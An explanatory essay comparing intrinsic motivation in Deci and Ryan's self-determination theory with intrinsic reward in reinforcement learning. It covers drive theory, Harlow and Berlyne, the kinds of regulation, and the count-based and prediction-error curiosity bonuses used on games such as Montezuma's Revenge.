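# Intrinsic Motivation in Self-Determination Theory and Intrinsic Reward in Reinforcement Learning

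## What do psychologists and reinforcement learning researchers each call intrinsic?

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person does something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. A child who works at a puzzle for an hour, unasked and with no prize for finishing, is intrinsically motivated in this sense. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from a numerical score, use the same word for certain kinds of score. For example, they use the term "intrinsic reward" for extra points that a program playing a video game earns whenever it enters a room it has not seen before, although the game itself awards nothing for this.

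In psychology, Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". In reinforcement learning, Barto, Singh and Chentanez's *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (2004) calls an artificial agent intrinsically motivated when it pursues an activity "for its own sake" rather than to solve a particular problem.

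The two similar-sounding sentences contrast "intrinsic" with different things. Ryan and Deci contrast it with extrinsic motivation, acting for a consequence that could in principle be obtained some other way, such as pay, praise or a grade. Their example is a student who does homework out of curiosity and another who does it to please a teacher. Both may work equally hard, but for different reasons. Barto and colleagues contrast it with a job that a designer has set, such as winning at backgammon, where the program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The engineering literature calls the reward for such a job extrinsic reward. "Task reward" is a less confusing name, since this reward need not have much to do with extrinsic motivation in people. The engineers' sentence also has a number in place of the psychologists' "satisfactions".

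### How a reinforcement learner works

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives the current state, a description of the situation such as the position on a board or the pixels on a screen, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward signal. A reward function determines which number each event produces. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing this policy to get more reward over the long run.

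"The long run" needs an exact meaning, and the usual one is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps after $r_{t+1}$ counts as $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The agent tries to maximize the expected return, which sometimes means giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later.

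The agent has to act before it knows the return, so it learns to predict it. A value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there on. A common variant, written $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The standard algorithm called Q-learning starts from a table of guesses, often all zero, and corrects one entry after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

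The agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in state $s'$. Its new estimate of that action's value is $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action available in $s'$. The term in brackets is the difference between the new and old estimates, and the agent moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the new one.

Suppose an agent in a corridor of three rooms gets a reward of 1 for leaving by the far door, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. On the first run, only the value of the last step changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second run, the step out of the middle room leads to a room whose exit step already has a value, so its own value rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. On the third run, the value of the step out of the first room rises to about 0.10. Value spreads back from the door by one room per run, until the values favor moving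 toward the door even in the first room.

But if the agent never finds the door, every $r$ is 0, every entry in the table is 0, the bracket is 0, and nothing changes however long the agent wanders. The simplest remedy is to pick a random action a small percentage of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest value so far. This works if random actions lead to a reward reasonably soon, as they do in chess. In *Knowledge and surprise*, a lecture on curiosity, the philosopher Nagel (2023) points out that chess games average 40 moves a side and that the program AlphaZero receives reward only for winning. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is much harder. It has 99 rooms, and the first reward is a key that the player can reach only by an exact route along ladders and ropes and over a skull. Nagel cites a 2018 estimate that random play gets the key about once in 500,000 attempts.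 A bonus for surprising or unfamiliar situations gives the agent nonzero rewards to learn from in the meantime, and agents with such a bonus do well at this game.

The Q-learning update does not depend on where the reward $r$ came from. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made this point in 1991, when he proposed that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning could also implement curiosity and boredom, without a separate system. Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) builds on this and adds that the theory takes the reward signal as given and does not cover how it is generated. Engineers can therefore make an agent curious mostly by choosing a reward function, but this does not necessarily make every reward function they choose "intrinsic". Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the term covers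 rewards that produce analogues of intrinsic motivation in artificial agents, so their definition relies on the psychological concept.

### Drives, and the behaviour they left out

Psychologists developed the idea of intrinsic motivation in reaction to two theories that dominated experimental psychology from the 1940s to the 1960s. B. F. Skinner held that rewards such as food or money motivate all behaviour. Clark Hull, in work published from 1943, traced behaviour to bodily deficits. In his theory, a lack of food or water produces a drive that energises the animal, and any action that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. Hull's basic drives were hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain.

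Hull's theory depends on a distinction between primary and secondary reward. A primary reward works without any learning, and for Hull it was always the reduction of a basic drive. A secondary reward is something initially neutral that becomes rewarding because it predicts a primary reward, as when a bell that regularly precedes food becomes attractive to a dog. Singh and colleagues match reinforcement learning's reward signal to primary reward and its value function to secondary reward. In the corridor above, the middle room is a secondary reward because reaching it has come to predict the door, even though the room itself gives no reward signal.

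In Hull's theory, curiosity has to be secondary, so a rat that likes to explore must do so because exploring has led it to food or safety before. This became hard to believe as contrary observations accumulated, several of which Nagel collects. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food explored their bedding before eating if someone had changed it while they were out of their cages. In experiments Carl Warden published in 1931, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a painfully electrified floor to reach new areas. Octopuses touch clams more when they are hungry, but they explore plastic toys as eagerly when full as when hungry.

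In the best-known case, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle of six catches, clasps and levers that came apart only in the right order. The monkeys got no food for solving it, but they worked at it for hours, until they could open it with high accuracy. Harlow reported that their learning curve looked like that of an animal learning under hunger or thirst. According to Deci and Ryan, whom Barto cites, Harlow's 1950 paper was the first to use the term "intrinsic motivation".

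One response was to add drives to Hull's list. Harlow and two co-workers proposed a manipulation drive, and others proposed drives for exploration and for activity for its own sake. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, argued that the word "drive" did not fit these additions, for reasons Barto sets out. An animal that wants to explore has no tissue deficit. Exploration has no equivalent of a full stomach and tends to decline gradually. The most serious problem is that Hull's rewards are all reductions in a drive, whereas an exploring animal seeks out novelty that excites it. If boredom is a falling exploratory drive, the theory implies that boredom rewards exploration, which nobody believes.

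White proposed instead to treat exploration, manipulation and play as forms of effectance motivation, an urge to affect the environment and deal with it competently. He thought Hull's theory was incomplete more than wrong. In his account, hunger and pain take over when they are pressing, and effectance motivation fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea of effectance to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of the pleasure of being a cause. Engineers also took an aim from White, whom Barto and colleagues cite for the view that intrinsically motivated activity builds a broad set of reusable skills, which the animal or program can later combine when a particular problem comes up.

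### What makes a thing interesting

An engineer has to decide which events should earn a reward, and an urge to have effects does not specify them. Among psychologists, Daniel Berlyne had the most to offer on this question. In a 1966 article for *Science*, which appeared in Spanish as Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, he argued that exploration is governed by novelty, surprise, incongruity, complexity and a few related properties. He called them collative because each depends on comparing one thing with another. For example, a picture is novel only compared with what the viewer has seen before, and an event is surprising only compared with what was expected. Berlyne noted that information theory could help to measure these properties, which is much of their appeal to people who need a formula.

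In one of his experiments, people looked at pairs of animal drawings over ten trials of ten seconds each. The drawing on one side stayed the same, while the drawing on the other side changed each time. Over the trials, people spent less time looking at the repeated drawing and more at the changing one. Looking time also increased with complexity up to a point, then fell. That point changes with age. Newborns look longer at a 2-by-2 checkerboard than at finer ones, while 20-week-old infants prefer a 24-by-24 board.

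Rats show the same shift. Barto describes a 1957 experiment by William Dember and colleagues, who put rats in a figure-eight runway with plainer walls on one loop and busier walls on the other. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, while rats that began in the busier loop rarely changed. Dember proposed that an animal prefers things slightly more complex than it is used to, and that as it gets used to them, it comes to prefer more complexity.

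Surprise already has a role in ordinary learning. The bracketed term in the Q-learning update measures a mismatch between expectation and outcome, as do the error terms in many other learning rules. These mismatches correct predictions without making the agent seek more of them. Barto insists on distinguishing this role from Berlyne's claim that surprise motivates an animal to go out of its way to find it. In reinforcement learning, Berlyne's claim means including surprise in the reward $r$ as well as using it to correct the table.

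### Why exploration counts as a primary reward

The experiments with hungry rats and busy monkeys don't settle the argument with Hull, because a learned reward can also be strong. A defender of Hull can always suppose that the animal was once rewarded for exploring and that nobody recorded it. In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) dismiss this as an unsatisfactory scientific explanation, but there is stronger evidence against it than the fact that it is convenient.

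Singh and colleagues rest their case that exploration is not a secondary reward on two findings. The first is that children explore very soon after birth. Exploration could become a secondary reward only if it had often come just before food or relief, and children that young have not lived long enough for this to happen. The second is that exploration stays rewarding. A secondary reward extinguishes, meaning that it loses its power unless the primary reward still follows it from time to time. For example, a bell stops mattering to a dog if food never follows it again. The chance to explore keeps its power even when no primary reward follows.

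Exploration does fade in one way, which makes the second finding easy to misread. Berlyne reports that a rat in a new enclosure moves about less as the place becomes familiar. It does so because the enclosure is no longer novel. The same rat is more likely to sniff at an object it has never encountered than at one it saw a few minutes ago, and its interest revives without a food reward.

Cautious exploration helps an animal find food and escape routes, and Singh and colleagues assume that evolution favoured it for that reason. The dispute was about whether each animal learns in its own lifetime that exploring is useful or is born finding it rewarding. They conclude that most of the evidence supports the second view. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, agrees that intrinsic motivations generate primary rewards. Because food and novelty are both primary rewards,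 the distinction between primary and secondary rewards cannot define "intrinsic" for a machine.

Something else must separate them, and the two opening cases suggest different candidates. Ryan and Deci would look to the child's satisfaction in the puzzle, which they trace to psychological needs such as competence and autonomy. The program's designer wrote a line of code that adds points for unseen rooms, and the program learns to collect those points exactly as it would any others. We can't tell from the shared word whether these are two instances of one kind of motivation, or whether "intrinsic" in reinforcement learning means only that the points come from somewhere other than the task.

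## What does self-determination theory say makes a motive intrinsic?

Self-determination theory is mainly the work of the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who set it out in a 1985 book and restated it in a 2017 book. They hold that a person's motive is intrinsic when they do an activity out of interest in it, and that this interest lasts only while they feel capable and free. A child absorbed in a puzzle will probably lose interest after making no progress for long enough, or if a parent starts giving orders.

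### Consequences that can come apart from the activity

People are extrinsically motivated when they act for a separable consequence, such as money or a grade. According to *Intrinsic Motivation*, a page on the theory's website, pride and shame are also separable consequences, because people feel them when they look back at what they have done. The pleasure that makes a motive intrinsic accompanies the activity itself. For example, a hill walker may enjoy the walking, or may mostly enjoy having one more summit on the list. Both feelings are in the walker's mind, but only the enjoyment of walking stops when the walking stops. Most walkers presumably have some of each, and few activities have a single motive, according to the same page.

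Psychologists also needed a definition they could use in a laboratory. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) write of "operationally separable" consequences, which are roughly those an experimenter can remove to see what happens. Ryan and Deci describe the usual experiment, in which a person works on a task and is then left alone with it, with other things to do and no reward or approval at stake. The more time the person spends on the task while alone, the higher their score for intrinsic motivation. The other common measure is to ask people how interesting and enjoyable they found the task.

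Early researchers studied what makes a task interesting, in response to Skinner, and which psychological needs it satisfies, in response to Hull. Deci and Ryan admit that this left people unsure whether interest or need satisfaction defines intrinsic motivation.

Deci and Ryan define intrinsic motivation by interest and hold that need satisfaction sustains it. They describe a man who sits down at the piano in the evening and gets lost in the music. He would not enjoy it if someone had forced him to play or if the piece were too hard for him, so his enjoyment depends on feeling free and competent, but he doesn't play in order to feel that way. Likewise, children benefit from play, "but they do not play to feel competent". A person who has come to feel useless may take up a task to feel competent, and Deci and Ryan do not count this as intrinsically motivated merely because it aims at a need.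 This complicates any comparison with a reinforcement learner, because its designer would have to decide whether the agent should pursue growing competence or whether growing competence is a condition for its pursuing something else.

### Which needs intrinsic motivation depends on

Deci and Ryan define a need as an innate psychological nutriment, something people must have to grow and stay well. They compare it to a plant's need for water, which we infer from seeing plants flourish with it and wither without it. A strong desire for something does not make it a need under this definition. They recognize only competence, autonomy and relatedness as needs, and claim that nobody develops well if any of the three goes unmet, whether or not the person values it. They reject dominance, acquisitiveness and self-abasement, which the psychologist Henry Murray included in his long 1938 list of needs,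 arguing that countless people are perfectly healthy without satisfying these.

These needs also work differently from Hull's drives. A hungry person looks for food more and more urgently, until it is hard to think of anything else. Someone whose psychological needs go unmet may try harder to satisfy them, but may also give up or settle for a substitute. In Hull's theory, an animal rests until a deficit disturbs it. Deci and Ryan instead assume that people are active by nature, so they don't have to explain all play as a response to a deficit.

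Di Domenico and Ryan (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, define competence as a sense of effectiveness and growing mastery in activities challenging enough to develop one's abilities. Autonomy is the sense that one's behaviour is willing and one's own, free of outside coercion and inner pressure. Relatedness, in Deci and Ryan's account, is the desire to love and care for others and to be loved and cared for in return.

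Intrinsic motivation does not depend equally on all three needs. Early experiments found that positive feedback raised it and negative feedback lowered it, and a 1984 study by Robert Vallerand and Greg Reid traced these effects to how competent people felt. However, praise raised intrinsic motivation only if people felt responsible for having done well and the praise was given in a way that left them feeling free. Deci and Ryan conclude that people must feel competent to be motivated at all, and must also feel autonomous for the motivation to be intrinsic. For example, a student who works only for a bribe may feel competent to earn it, but is not intrinsically motivated.

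Relatedness has a weaker role. In a 1976 experiment, children showed very little intrinsic motivation for an interesting activity when the adult with them ignored their attempts to interact. Infants also explore more when they are securely attached to a parent. But many people enjoy hiking or playing solitaire alone, so Deci and Ryan treat relatedness as a background condition that makes interest more likely but need not be present in the activity itself.

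Autonomy is the most distinctive requirement. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, the state of complete absorption in a task that is just manageable, also describes activities that people do for their own sake. It covers challenge and competence in detail but, as Di Domenico and Ryan note, does not formally include autonomy.

### Information or control

Deci and Ryan's idea of autonomy comes from Richard deCharms, who wrote in 1968 about the perceived locus of causality, or where an action seems to a person to begin. The locus is internal if people feel that they are the origin of what they do, and external if the action seems to come from a deadline, a reward or somebody else's wishes. Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomy from independence and individualism, though people often take it to mean one of these.

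This is different from having control over results. A student may know that her grade depends entirely on how hard she works and still feel that the grade makes her work. The locus of causality is then external, even though she controls the outcome.

In their 1985 book, Deci and Ryan used this idea to explain how outside events change intrinsic motivation, and called the explanation cognitive evaluation theory. In Ryan and Deci's summary, an event that makes people feel competent can raise their intrinsic motivation, provided they also feel that their behaviour is self-determined. An event that makes them feel controlled lowers it. The same event can have either effect. When a teacher fills the margin of an essay with comments, one student may take them as information about where the argument fails, and another as a sign that the teacher is watching for mistakes. In the theory, an event's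 functional significance is how a person interprets it, which *Intrinsic Motivation* links to temperament and personal history.

Researchers could easily make a theory like this fit any result after the fact, by calling an event informative if interest rose and controlling if it fell. To test the theory, they have to measure the feeling of autonomy separately. Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci did so in a 1996 puzzle-solving experiment, which Deci and Ryan describe. People competed in a setting that either pressured them to win or did not. Those under pressure showed less intrinsic motivation afterwards, and participants' reports of how autonomous they had felt accounted for the difference.

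In other experiments, threats, surveillance, evaluation and deadlines lowered intrinsic motivation, while offering a choice or acknowledging people's feelings raised it. Deci and Ryan class most expected rewards as controlling, which has caused a long dispute about the evidence. They also limit the theory to activities that a person already finds interesting. Ryan and Deci say that good conditions catalyse intrinsic motivation rather than cause it, so a free choice between two dull forms would not make someone want to fill in either for its own sake.

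### One student and five kinds of reason

After early childhood, most of what people do is not intrinsically motivated. Ryan and Deci therefore needed to explain why people do uninteresting things, and especially why some do them resentfully and others willingly. They sort the reasons by how far people have internalised them, that is, made them their own.

A student, Leah, might write a history essay every week because her parents would otherwise take away her phone. This is external regulation, in which other people control the consequences and Leah complies. Skinner's theory included no other kind of motivation. Deci and Ryan expect her to stop writing once the threat is gone.

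Now suppose her parents have stopped checking. Leah still writes, because she would feel guilty if she didn't and because finishing an essay lets her think well of herself. She now rewards and punishes herself as her parents used to. Deci and Ryan call this introjected regulation, and borrow the therapist Fritz Perls's image of swallowing a rule without digesting it. Leah is likely to keep writing longer than she would under external regulation, but she still feels pushed, and part of her doesn't want to write.

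If Leah decides to become a journalist and comes to see the essays as useful practice, her regulation becomes identified. She accepts the value of the work and does it more willingly, even on evenings when it bores her. Her regulation becomes integrated when she has also worked out how the work fits with the other things she cares about, such as local politics and having time for her friends. Nothing about the writing then feels imposed, but Ryan and Deci still class her motivation as extrinsic because she is writing for the sake of something else.

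Finally, Leah may write because she likes working out what happened and why, and loses track of time while doing it. This is intrinsic motivation. She would do it even if it were no use to her career.

The five kinds run from least to most self-determined, but people don't have to pass through them in order. Ryan and Deci point out that a controlling mentor can make someone stop valuing an activity, and that a person who starts an activity for a reward may discover that it is interesting. Leah also doesn't come to enjoy writing simply by accepting the reasons for it more fully. An integrated motive is the most self-determined kind of extrinsic motive, and it usually stays extrinsic.

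In 1989 Ryan and James Connell tested the order by asking elementary school children how far various reasons for doing schoolwork applied to them. Answers about neighbouring kinds of reason correlated more strongly than answers about distant ones, as the theory implies. Children with more introjected reasons tried hard, but were also more anxious and coped worse with failure. Children with more identified reasons also tried hard, and enjoyed school more. The study supports the order of four of the kinds, but it did not include integrated regulation, and correlations cannot show that introjection caused the anxiety.

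A 1994 experiment by Deci and three colleagues gives better evidence that introjection is something distinct. They gave people an uninteresting task and up to three kinds of support: a meaningful reason for doing it, an acknowledgement that it was dull, and an emphasis on choice. Afterwards, people could continue or do something else. Among those given two or three kinds of support, people who continued for longer reported more enjoyment and a greater feeling of freedom. Among those given one or none, people who continued for longer reported less of both. Deci and Ryan take this to mean that the people with less support had only introjected the task. The result also shows a weakness in using free time to measure intrinsic motivation, since people can continue a task out of guilt as well as interest.

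Relatedness matters more here than for intrinsic motivation. People mostly begin uninteresting tasks because someone they feel close to, or want to feel close to, values those tasks. Ryan and Deci say closeness and a sense of competence may be enough for a person to introject a rule, but integrating it also requires support for autonomy.

The table sets out Leah's reasons according to three questions that are easy to confuse.

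| Leah's reason for writing | Is the reason inside her? | Does she accept it as her own? | Does she write for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External: keeping her phone | No | No | No |
| Introjected: avoiding guilt | Yes | No | No |
| Identified: practice for journalism | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Integrated: practice that fits her other values | Yes | Fully | No |
| Intrinsic: interest in the work | Yes | Fully | Yes |

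According to the theory's website, "not all internal motivation is intrinsic motivation". Popular explanations often consider only where a motive comes from. Simply Psychology's *Extrinsic vs. Intrinsic Motivation*, for instance, gives the fundamental difference as whether motivation comes from within or from outside. By that test, Leah's guilt would be an intrinsic motive, even though she does not accept it as her own and writes to get rid of it. Her integrated reasons are both internal and her own, but when she acts on them she still isn't writing for its own sake. Similarly, the fact that an agent computes a reward internally shows only where the reward comes from, which is not enough to make it intrinsic in the theory's sense.

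### Is it enough for the means and the end to merge?

Other psychologists accept that an intrinsically motivated activity is its own end but dispute what this requires. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, define intrinsic motivation as the perceived fusion of a means with its end, so people are intrinsically motivated to the degree that they experience an activity and its goal as one thing. They expect fusion to be stronger when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, when the connection between them is unique, when they seem similar, and when the goal soon follows the activity.

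All of these conditions concern the link between the activity and the goal, so in principle almost any goal could fuse with an activity, even money. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley (2022) describe an employee who is energised by an upcoming bonus and so immersed in pursuing it that the work probably feels like an end in itself. They count this as intrinsic motivation. For Deci and Ryan, a bonus is a clear example of a separable consequence, however immersed the employee is in pursuing it.

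The two accounts differ in how much weight they give to the experience itself. If the firm cancelled the bonus and the employee soon lost interest, Deci and Ryan would have good reason to say that the motive had been extrinsic all along. On the fusion account, the motive could have been intrinsic while the experience lasted. The fusion account handles differences of degree well, and it offers a reason why an immediate benefit should make work feel more like its own reward than a distant benefit would. But it doesn't treat autonomy as a separate factor. An employee could be fully absorbed in earning a bonus and also feel controlled by it, and Deci and Ryan would treat that feeling of control as decisive.

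In a 2004 article, the American psychologist Steven Reiss proposed that people have sixteen basic desires, including curiosity, power, order, social contact and vengeance, and pursue each for its own sake. He argued that satisfying each desire brings a different kind of satisfaction, and he denied that there is a single kind of intrinsic motivation. He also held that enjoyment is a by-product of getting what one desires, so it cannot define an intrinsic motive.

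Deci and Ryan's objection to Murray's list also applies to vengeance, which is not a need because plenty of people live well without it. But someone who wants revenge may want nothing further from it, and the objection doesn't explain why "intrinsic" should be reserved for interest. Deci and Ryan can reply that their narrower category lets them predict things that a list of desires does not, such as how people respond to surveillance. This is a good reason to keep the category, but it doesn't show that interest is the only thing people want for its own sake.

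### Are the needs black boxes?

Murayama and Jach (2025) raise a more recent objection, to the needs themselves, in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*. Their main example is the need for competence. Psychologists observe that people explore, practise and look for feedback, and explain this by a need to master the environment. Murayama and Jach call such a need a black box, because it names a source of the behaviour without explaining the mechanism that produces it. They worry that the explanation sounds complete, so researchers stop looking for the mechanism. They don't object that it is circular, because they grant that a need for competence can predict behaviour beyond what it was proposed to explain.

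Black boxes such as the need for competence are also hard to define. Psychologists say that satisfying this need raises intrinsic motivation, but it isn't clear whether the need is separate from intrinsic motivation or part of it. Murayama and Jach give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves maths exam results. Self-esteem might also affect the results, so the researcher could adjust for it statistically. But if self-esteem is part of feeling competent, the adjustment removes some of the effect under study. Researchers can't tell which analysis is right without knowing what the need for competence consists of.

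As an alternative, they describe a loop. An agent notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill the gap, and looks for the information if the estimate is high enough. Finding it feels rewarding, which makes the agent value similar information more in future. The new knowledge also reveals further gaps, so the search continues. Researchers have built models of this type into robots. From the outside, such an agent seems to want mastery, although no part of it represents a need for competence. Murayama and Jach suggest that "need for competence" is a name people give to a pattern in behaviour and experience, and that the underlying processes cause the behaviour.

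If they are right, the same underlying process could drive curiosity in machines and people. Sheldon and Ryan (2025), in *Beyond reductionism*, object that the model assumes the motivation it is supposed to replace. The loop starts when someone becomes aware of a gap in their knowledge, but people who don't want to know something won't notice or care that they don't know it. The model also doesn't explain what makes information rewarding. Sheldon and Ryan argue that low-level computations are part of how people carry out their motives, but the motives still explain why people act. For example, a person who decides to become a researcher will organise years of daily behaviour around that goal. They add that training teachers to support autonomy reliably improves students' motivation and performance.

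Andrew Elliot and Nicolas Sommet take a middle position in another commentary on the article. They agree that psychologists often define motives poorly and that research on the lower-level processes is badly needed. But they argue that a motive can emerge from simpler processes and still have an influence of its own. They want explanations at several levels, chosen to suit the purpose.

Murayama and Jach answer that they never meant to abolish the higher-level concepts, and concede that some of their sentences suggested otherwise. They agree with another commentator, Jurjako, who likens such concepts to the equator. On this view, a need is a useful fiction that helps people predict and explain behaviour but doesn't directly cause it. They also make the fair point that the teaching studies can show that training teachers helped their students, but that it is much harder to show that the training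 did so by satisfying a need for autonomy.

Sheldon and Ryan are right that the loop needs a starting preference, and Murayama and Jach had already acknowledged that it contains something like a motivation to seek rewarding information. But that preference is a much smaller assumption than a general need for competence, and researchers can test it piece by piece. The loop's larger gap is that it deals with knowledge and mastery but has no counterpart to autonomy, which Deci and Ryan consider essential to intrinsic motivation.

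Another commentary, by Ruud Custers, Baruch Eitam and Tory Higgins, offers a possible starting point for explaining autonomy. It cites experiments in which people came to favour movements whose effects they could predict well, independently of any tangible reward. This might explain part of the satisfaction people get from making things happen. However, a mechanism for autonomy would also have to distinguish between Leah writing out of guilt and Leah absorbed in the work, and she can predict the effects of her keystrokes equally well in both cases.

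## How are novelty, surprise, learning and control turned into rewards?

Berlyne thought that novelty and surprise make things interesting, and White thought that animals have an urge to affect their surroundings. To use either idea in reinforcement learning, an engineer has to turn it into a number that the agent can compute at every step. Most of the formulas proposed since 1990 belong to four families. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely met, a prediction-error bonus for events it failed to predict, and learning progress for predicting better than before. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can affect what it senses later.

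These rewards can send an agent to different places. For example, an agent with no task might move between three rooms. The first room is bare. The second has a screen of 64 pixels, each turning black or white at random at every step. The third has a lever with four positions that control two lamps: both off, only the left on, only the right on, or both on.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus depends only on how often the agent has been in a state:

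$$r = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the bonus. The program keeps a table of counts, adds one to a state's entry at each visit, and feeds the bonus as reward to an ordinary method such as Q-learning. With $\beta = 1$, the agent receives 1 on its first visit to the bare room, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth.

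Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues explain the square root in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). An agent's uncertainty about what an action does shrinks with the square root of the number of times it has tried the action, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tries. The bonus shrinks at the same rate. In 2008 Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman used a bonus of this form, with a separate count for each action in each state, and proved a limit on how far their agent could fall short of the best possible behaviour. A bonus of $1/N$ shrinks faster, reaching 0.01 at the hundredth visit. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks this fast can give the same kind of guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

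The bonus is meant to make the agent collect data where its estimates are poor, and the reasoning behind it doesn't refer to curiosity. Bellemare and colleagues say intrinsic motivation research started from a different scientific question.

A table of counts is useless for a video game, where the exact same image hardly ever comes up twice and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues' solution is a pseudo-count. They train a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability it gives an image before training on it, and $\rho'$ the probability it gives the same image just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with $\hat N$ sightings of this image among $\hat n$ in total, the two probabilities would be

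$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

Solving the two equations for the unknown count gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

For example, if training on the image once more raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is $0.10 \times 0.89 / 0.01$, or about 9. If the probability rises only to 0.1009, the pseudo-count is about 100, because the probability changes little when the model has already trained on many similar images.

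They tested the idea on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different positions at each crossing, so counting identical images would miss repeated events. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real count. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting point about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, but the starting point still had the higher one.

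Within 50 million frames, an agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. One run with the bonus reached 6,600 points, while most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

Counting fails on the random screen. Its 64 pixels can form $2^{64}$ different images, so practically every image is new and a table of counts gives the full bonus of 1 at every step. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, say that extensions of counting to large state spaces have the same problem. According to the formula, though, whether they do should depend on the density model. If a model had fully learned that the pixels are coin flips, one more image would not change its probabilities, so $\rho'$ would equal $\rho$, the pseudo-count would be infinite and the bonus would be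 zero.

A count bonus can also fall while the agent remains ignorant because, as Baldassarre points out, counting measures how often a state has come up, not how well the agent has learned it. An agent that has stood beside the lever 100 times without touching it gets the same 0.1 as an agent that has mastered the lever in the same number of visits. Strehl and Littman's separate counts for each action largely avoid this problem, since the untried lever positions would still have counts of zero.

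### Rewarding surprise

Schmidhuber's first proposal was to reward the agent for being wrong. Schmidhuber (2010) dates it to 1990. The agent has a world model, a network that it trains to predict the next observation from the current one and its action. The reward is the size of the model's error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

At each step the agent predicts what will happen, acts, and compares the prediction with the result. It uses the error both to correct its world model and to reward the action that led to the surprise. Each correction improves the model's predictions about that part of the world, so the reward there falls and the agent moves on, which is how Schmidhuber meant to produce boredom.

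This works well for the lever. If 0 is off and 1 is on, an agent that knows nothing about the lamps can do no better than predict 0.5 for each, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per lamp. The error drops to zero as the agent learns what each lever position does. The bare room is even easier to predict and soon gives no reward.

The screen also gives a reward of 0.25 per pixel, and this never falls. The best forecast for a coin flip is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent trains. Once the agent has learned the lever and the bare room, the screen is the only remaining source of reward, so a reward meant to produce curiosity makes the agent watch static. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Schmidhuber had already described it in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), which says that in a world with random events,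 the agent will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable.

An event can be unpredictable to a robot without being random. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that keeps running fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The laws of mechanics determine the bounce, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it.

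Pathak and colleagues tried to keep the prediction-error reward and change what the agent predicts. They consider an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Predicting every pixel of every leaf is hopeless, and the leaves make no difference to the agent anyway. So they have one network compress each image $s_t$ into a list of features, $\phi(s_t)$. Another network, the inverse model, looks at the features of two successive images and has to say which action the agent took between them. Training these networks together favours features that help to identify the action, and the position of a leaf doesn't help. A forward model $f$ then predicts the next features, and its error is the reward:

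$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert f(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the scale. With these features, the agent should ignore the random screen, because the pixels carry no information about the agent's actions.

They tested the method in a nine-room maze built from the game *Doom*, where the only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. The shortest route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. Agents with the curiosity reward needed far fewer interactions to reach the goal. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with only the curiosity reward got through a significant part of the first level, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

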